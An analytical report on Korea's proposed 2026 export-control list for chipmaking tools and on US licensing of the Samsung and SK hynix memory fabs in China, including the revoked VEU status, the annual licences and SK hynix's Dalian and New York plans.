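Korea added 21 items to its strategic list in February 2025. The current codes for chipmaking tools, 3B901 to 3B904, may date from that revision. On 13 July 2026 the industry ministry proposed replacing them with 3B501 to 3B504 and adding more equipment. It took comments until 12 August and planned for the changes to take effect on 1 September.

BKL, a Korean law firm also known as Bae, Kim & Lee, lists the main additions. They include machines for growing crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium, more lithography equipment, and pellicles, the thin covers that protect the patterned masks in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The longest group covers deposition:

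- ALD equipment
- tools that deposit cobalt by plating, or from gases to fill small openings
- tools that fill openings with tungsten selectively from the bottom up
- tools that deposit ruthenium from organometallic compounds, which bind a metal to carbon-based molecules
- plasma tools that fill deep gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with an insulator, without leaving voids
- tools that form metal contacts in several steps inside one chamber
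- tools that move wafers between several chambers under high vacuum or inert gas

These additions affect Korean companies, especially Jusung, more than the lithography ones do.

Korea's deposition entries resemble the US list of core tools, which also covers ALD and deposition of tungsten and ruthenium, but the two may not be equivalent because the US entries have detailed technical limits. The US list also includes some etchers and cleaning machines, which are not among the main additions that BKL describes. Korea's controls would therefore be narrower unless its existing entries cover those tools.

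Japan has kept revising its controls since 2023. Changes to its list of critical and emerging technologies took effect on 28 May 2025 (Japan's trade ministry, 2025, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）*). The ministry scheduled further revisions for 14 February 2026. Korea would have to keep updating its own list to stay aligned with Japan's.

The Korean proposal would also end the requirement that exporters submit a separate written undertaking. Instead, the rules themselves would require exporters to check the identities of the buyer, recipient and end user before applying. If doubts arose about a party's identity or intended use, even after the export, exporters would have to stop dealing with that party and consult the ministry. BKL expects little change in daily practice because exporters already have these duties.

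None of the changes BKL describes would commit the ministry to refusing sales that the US would refuse. Without that commitment, the new codes would not qualify Korea for the equivalent-controls exemption.

### Example: selling an ALD tool to a Chinese memory fab

Suppose a Korean company wants to ship two ALD machines from Korea to a Chinese memory fab that is not on the US Entity List. Neither machine matches an older Korean entry, and no footnote 5 company is involved. The first machine deposits tungsten and meets the US description of a core tool. The second deposits an insulating film and matches no US core entry.

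| Machine | Before the Korean change | After the change, if adopted as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten ALD tool on the US core list | US licence only | Korean permit and US licence, or only a Korean permit if BIS accepts Korea's controls as equivalent |
| Insulator ALD tool outside the US core list | Neither | Korean permit if Korea's ALD entry covers it, otherwise neither |

For the first machine, the Korean change requires an additional application unless BIS recognises Korea's controls. Even if BIS does recognise them, the change is unlikely to make the sale possible.

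The second machine could be affected more. If Korea copied the US specifications, the company could still ship it without permission from either government, but if Korea controlled ALD equipment more broadly, the company would need a Korean permit for a sale that the United States does not restrict.

### Permit delays and enforcement

Korean toolmakers were already reporting problems when the new list was due to take effect. Oral (2026) reports in *Çip ihracatında izin krizi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, that some permits that used to take a few days now take more than two months. Oral also reports that companies are redesigning products to get around the restrictions, which raises costs by up to 20%. These figures cover some permits and the highest cost increases, so they are a poor guide to a typical sale.

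The article appeared on 15 September 2026, two weeks after the new entries were due to start. An application that had taken two months by then must have been filed by mid-July, so the new entries cannot be the original cause of such delays. Older entries or slower reviews are more likely causes. The redesigns suggest that some companies can keep a product outside the controls by changing its specifications, though doing so has drawbacks.

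Customs enforcement has increased too. The Korea Customs Service found trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won from January to May 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Yoon & Yang. Illegal exports of strategic items accounted for 243 billion won, or about a third. These totals cover all kinds of goods and may include few chip tools or none.

The higher total may partly reflect more investigators. The customs service set up a trade-security task force in February 2025, placed dedicated units at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices that December, and created a permanent investigation division in February 2026. Export controls also cover more items. The number that need a catch-all licence for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026.

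Exporting a strategic item without a permit can lead to criminal penalties and a ban of up to three years on exporting such items. Korean courts often impose fines or suspended prison sentences even in large cases, according to Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026).

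## US permission to equip the Samsung and SK hynix plants in China

Samsung and SK hynix run three large memory fabs in China that rely on US chipmaking tools. From October 2022 to the end of 2025, the US government let the companies bring in most of these tools without a licence for each shipment. Since January 2026 they have needed annual licences, which cover running the fabs but not expanding or upgrading them. SK hynix asked for more equipment for its Dalian plant in autumn 2026 and had not received approval by early December.

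### The three plants

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The table gives estimates of each plant's share of its owner's total output of that type of chip. The 2025 figures are projections from TrendForce's *U.S. Revokes China Chipmaking Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK hynix* (2025), and the 2026 figures are from 정's *美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권* (2026).

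| Plant | Press estimates, October 2023 | TrendForce, 2025 | 정, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an (NAND) | 40% | 30–35% | about 40% |
| SK hynix, Wuxi (DRAM) | 40% | 35–40% | 30–40% |
| SK hynix, Dalian (NAND) | 20% | 40–45% | no figure |

The estimates for Dalian differ so much that they may not measure the same thing. 정 gives no source for the 2026 figures, which may repeat older estimates.

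The plants make general-purpose memory rather than high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, but some of it counts as advanced under US rules. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2025 that the Dalian plant was understood to make 192-layer NAND, well above the US threshold of 128 layers.

In 2020, SK hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business in Dalian, but Intel continued to operate the plant until SK hynix made the final payment in March 2025. The US permissions for the plant were therefore in Intel's name.

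### How the permissions changed

| Permission | What suppliers could ship | Who had to apply | Expansion or upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year authorisation, from October 2022 | Items needed to maintain current production | No further applications | Unclear |
| VEU status, expanded in October 2023 | Almost anything for making NAND in Xi'an or DRAM in Wuxi, and a narrower list for Dalian | No application for each shipment | Not barred by the published lists, except through the ban on extreme ultraviolet tools |
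| Annual licences, for 2026 | Certain equipment, in limited quantities | Chipmakers submit yearly lists, under the system Washington proposed | Not allowed |

#### The authorisation of October 2022

The first US controls disrupted supplies within days. Park and Kim report in *US Semiconductor Equipment Supply from China Halted... Korean Industry Faces Fallout* that US toolmakers, including KLA, told chipmakers with fabs in China that they were halting equipment deliveries from 7 October and technical services from 12 October. Korea's industry ministry began preparing for case-by-case licensing.

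SK hynix soon received a one-year reprieve. The company said in a statement, quoted in *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year* (Baek, 2022), that BIS had authorised it and its existing suppliers to continue "activities necessary to maintain current production". It also said the approval covered equipment for the "development and production" of DRAM. Development could include work on newer chips, so the two descriptions leave it unclear how far the company could upgrade.

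Kim and Jeong report in *Hynix's Dalian in China and TSMC's Nanjing Factory Also* that Intel announced a separate one-year approval for Dalian. Unnamed industry sources said Samsung had received the same exemption, but Samsung declined to comment.

#### Validated end-user status

Seoul and Washington then negotiated a longer-lasting arrangement. They set up a working group on export controls in November 2022, and by May 2023 they were discussing separate equipment standards for chipmakers from outside China, according to industry sources cited by KED Global. Caixin's *Samsung and SK Hynix China Factories Win U.S. Waivers* (2023) reported that South Korea's presidential office announced the result on 9 October 2023. BIS announced it four days later.

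The agreement used the validated end-user (VEU) programme, under which an approved plant can receive listed US goods without a licence for each shipment. SK hynix's Wuxi plant had been in the programme since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an plant since 2013. The rule in the Federal Register (2023) widened what the plants could receive. From 17 October, suppliers could ship any item subject to US export rules that was needed to develop or produce NAND in Xi'an or DRAM in Wuxi. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, along with its parts, software and technology. The rule also lifted restrictions on support from US persons, so American engineers could keep working at the plants.

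The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists several conditions the plants had to meet: civilian use only, prior US approval of customers, and technology protection requirements and roadmaps. Validated end-user (VEU) status had no expiry date, but a US government committee could withdraw it.

The 2023 rule names only SK hynix's Wuxi plant, though press reports often describe the decision as covering all of the company's Chinese plants. The validated end-user (VEU) list that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 still had the Dalian plant under Intel's name and authorized specific categories of equipment and technology for it, rather than nearly everything. Dalian would have needed some other permission for controlled items outside those categories.

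VEU status also mattered to Korean toolmakers because its wording covered goods shipped from any country if they were subject to US rules. When the United States extended its controls to foreign-made core tools in December 2024, Korean suppliers could therefore keep shipping such tools to Xi'an and Wuxi under VEU status, until that status ended.

### Why Washington revoked VEU status

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end the arrangement. Its rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed all three plants from the list with effect from 31 December, 120 days after publication. BIS expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year, taking 495 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That is roughly the time needed to complete the form and does not include the wait for a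 decision. According to TrendForce, the Korea Economic Daily reported that the companies could face delays of three to nine months in getting equipment for routine maintenance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that the old system was unfair to US companies. No US-owned fab in China could import tools so freely, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads BIS, said such loopholes put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS said it would license equipment for running existing fabs but did not intend to allow expansion or upgrades.

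This argument makes more sense for US chipmakers than for US toolmakers, which stood to lose sales. Shares in Lam Research fell 4.4% after the announcement, and Applied Materials and KLA each fell almost 3%, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Washington may also have wanted leverage over Beijing. When the Commerce Department first raised the possibility of revocation in June, a White House official said the government was "just laying the groundwork" in case its trade truce with China collapsed.

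Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told Reuters that without further steps against YMTC and CXMT, the decision could open up market space for Chinese companies at Korean companies' expense. Reuters added that Chinese toolmakers and Micron, the largest US memory maker, might also benefit.

Market data since then fit the warning about YMTC but do not show that the revocation caused its gains. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by 정. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5%, and SK hynix's from 20% to 17%. The combined share of all other suppliers fell proportionally more than either Korean company's, from 16% to 11%. Licensing of the Korean plants cannot explain that drop, so YMTC was probably gaining for other reasons as well. Micron is among those other suppliers, so there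 is also little sign that it benefited in this market.

### The annual licences

After the revocation, Korea's industry ministry told the Commerce Department that stable operation of the plants mattered to the global chip supply chain. In September 2025, US officials presented Korean officials with a "site license" that would approve a year's supplies in exact quantities, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix*. The chipmakers would submit detailed lists of the equipment, parts and materials they needed, The Tribune reported.

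On 30 December, the day before VEU status ended, two unnamed people told Reuters that Washington had granted both companies annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard. The companies declined to comment. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) later supported the account, reporting that SK hynix received approval to bring in equipment in 2026, subject to quantity limits.

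Seoul therefore avoided separate approval for every machine but did not recover the open-ended permission it had won in 2023. It is unclear how much Korean negotiators contributed to this outcome, because BIS had already promised in August to license equipment for existing fabs.

Quantity limits let Washington enforce the ban on expansion. If a fab needs to replace four worn-out etchers and its licence allows only four, it cannot add a fifth to increase output. But the limits make planning harder, since a company has to predict breakdowns and spare-part needs up to a year ahead.

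The ban on upgrades will become more costly over time, especially for NAND. NAND makers fit more data onto each wafer by stacking more layers. If each layer holds the same amount, a wafer with 288 layers stores 50% more than one with 192. The extra layers usually raise a wafer's cost by a smaller percentage than its capacity, so a fab that stays at 192 layers gradually becomes less competitive. Taller stacks also need deeper holes, which often require new etching and deposition tools.

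The companies were still negotiating their 2027 permits in early November 2026, according to Nam, and no approval had been reported by early December. The delay is not necessarily a bad sign, because news of the 2026 licences came only two days before the new year.

### The Dalian request

SK hynix wants to install US tools at its second Dalian plant, in an empty cleanroom (the dust-controlled space where a fab's machines stand). The cleanroom is identified as "Mod B" (이, 2026, *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*). According to Nam, SK hynix argues that Washington should allow the installation because the company would be using an existing room rather than building a new facility.

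The argument is somewhat persuasive if the US aims to stop companies from building new fabs. But BIS said in August 2025 that it would not license tools "to expand capacity", and filling an empty room with machines expands capacity even in an existing building. Unnamed sources also told Reuters that SK hynix needed to make more sophisticated NAND in China, which would count as an upgrade.

Most of what is known about the talks comes from the same people, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Executives from Solidigm, SK hynix's US storage subsidiary, met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended an early meeting, where officials seemed eager to reach a deal. But in late October, Kessler maintained that Washington did not want more US tools going to China for expansion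 or upgrades. The department had not formally refused a licence, and the two sides were negotiating a separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027.

Commerce would have had to grant a licence, and the Treasury Department would also have had to waive restrictions on investment in China. One of the people said Treasury was waiting to see what Commerce did.

#### The New York factory

SK hynix had linked the request to an investment the Trump administration wanted. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time, according to Reuters' sources. The company wanted extra output from Dalian to help pay for them. Lee argues that this shows a wider conflict in US policy, because Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it is trying to attract. If Washington had approved the request, it would have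 accepted more advanced NAND production in China in return for production in the United States, and Samsung could have asked for the same terms.

Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul confirmed the decision and said it was unfortunate that the administration "could not clear a path" for the investment, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Oneida County's executive office told reporters that Solidigm had also ended its option to lease the site. The county executive, Anthony Picente, said the company still needed licensing and that a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

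These statements confirm that Solidigm withdrew and that licensing was unresolved, but they do not prove that the licence delay was the deciding factor. Unnamed sources reported that Solidigm had made the New York plan conditional on approval for Dalian, and that the licences were still outstanding on 4 December. Solidigm has said only that it is considering locations around the world and has made no decision.

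One of Reuters' sources said the slowdown in NAND also contributed to the decision. Prices fell across all NAND product lines in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times. SK hynix had already suspended a review of a Solidigm stock market listing, which could have raised money for new plants.

The empty cleanroom means lost or delayed orders for Korean toolmakers. They can ship ordinary tools to Dalian without a US licence, but SK hynix has little reason to buy them if it cannot get the US machines needed for other steps on the same production line.

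### Chinese and Korean alternatives

Samsung and SK hynix have quietly tested Chinese chipmaking tools as a precaution against tighter US limits on exports and servicing, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). The tools cost 20–30% less than Western ones and reportedly include AMEC etchers intended for the companies' Chinese fabs.

A chipmaker can test a new etcher without committing to buy it. Engineers have to show that the machine can produce working chips as reliably as the existing one, which can take months. Even without an order, a successful trial would give the companies a backup supplier and a stronger position in price talks.

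Etchers from AMEC would mainly threaten US and Japanese suppliers at first. The greater risk for Korean toolmakers is that Samsung and SK hynix might next try Chinese deposition and cleaning tools. The two companies' plants in China take an estimated half of Korea's equipment exports to the country, so Korean toolmakers could lose sales even if they kept all their customers among Chinese chipmakers.

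The companies also reportedly plan to replace some tools from Mattson, a Chinese-owned toolmaker based in California, with Korean or US ones, which could bring Korean suppliers new orders. Mattson makes photoresist strippers and rapid heating tools, and PSK is an obvious candidate to replace some of the strippers.

However, replacing a Chinese-owned supplier could create legal risks in China. A Chinese government decree lets officials investigate foreign companies that stop dealing with Chinese ones in breach of normal market principles, according to 정. US agencies have warned that companies may face penalties there even for looking for alternatives to Chinese suppliers.
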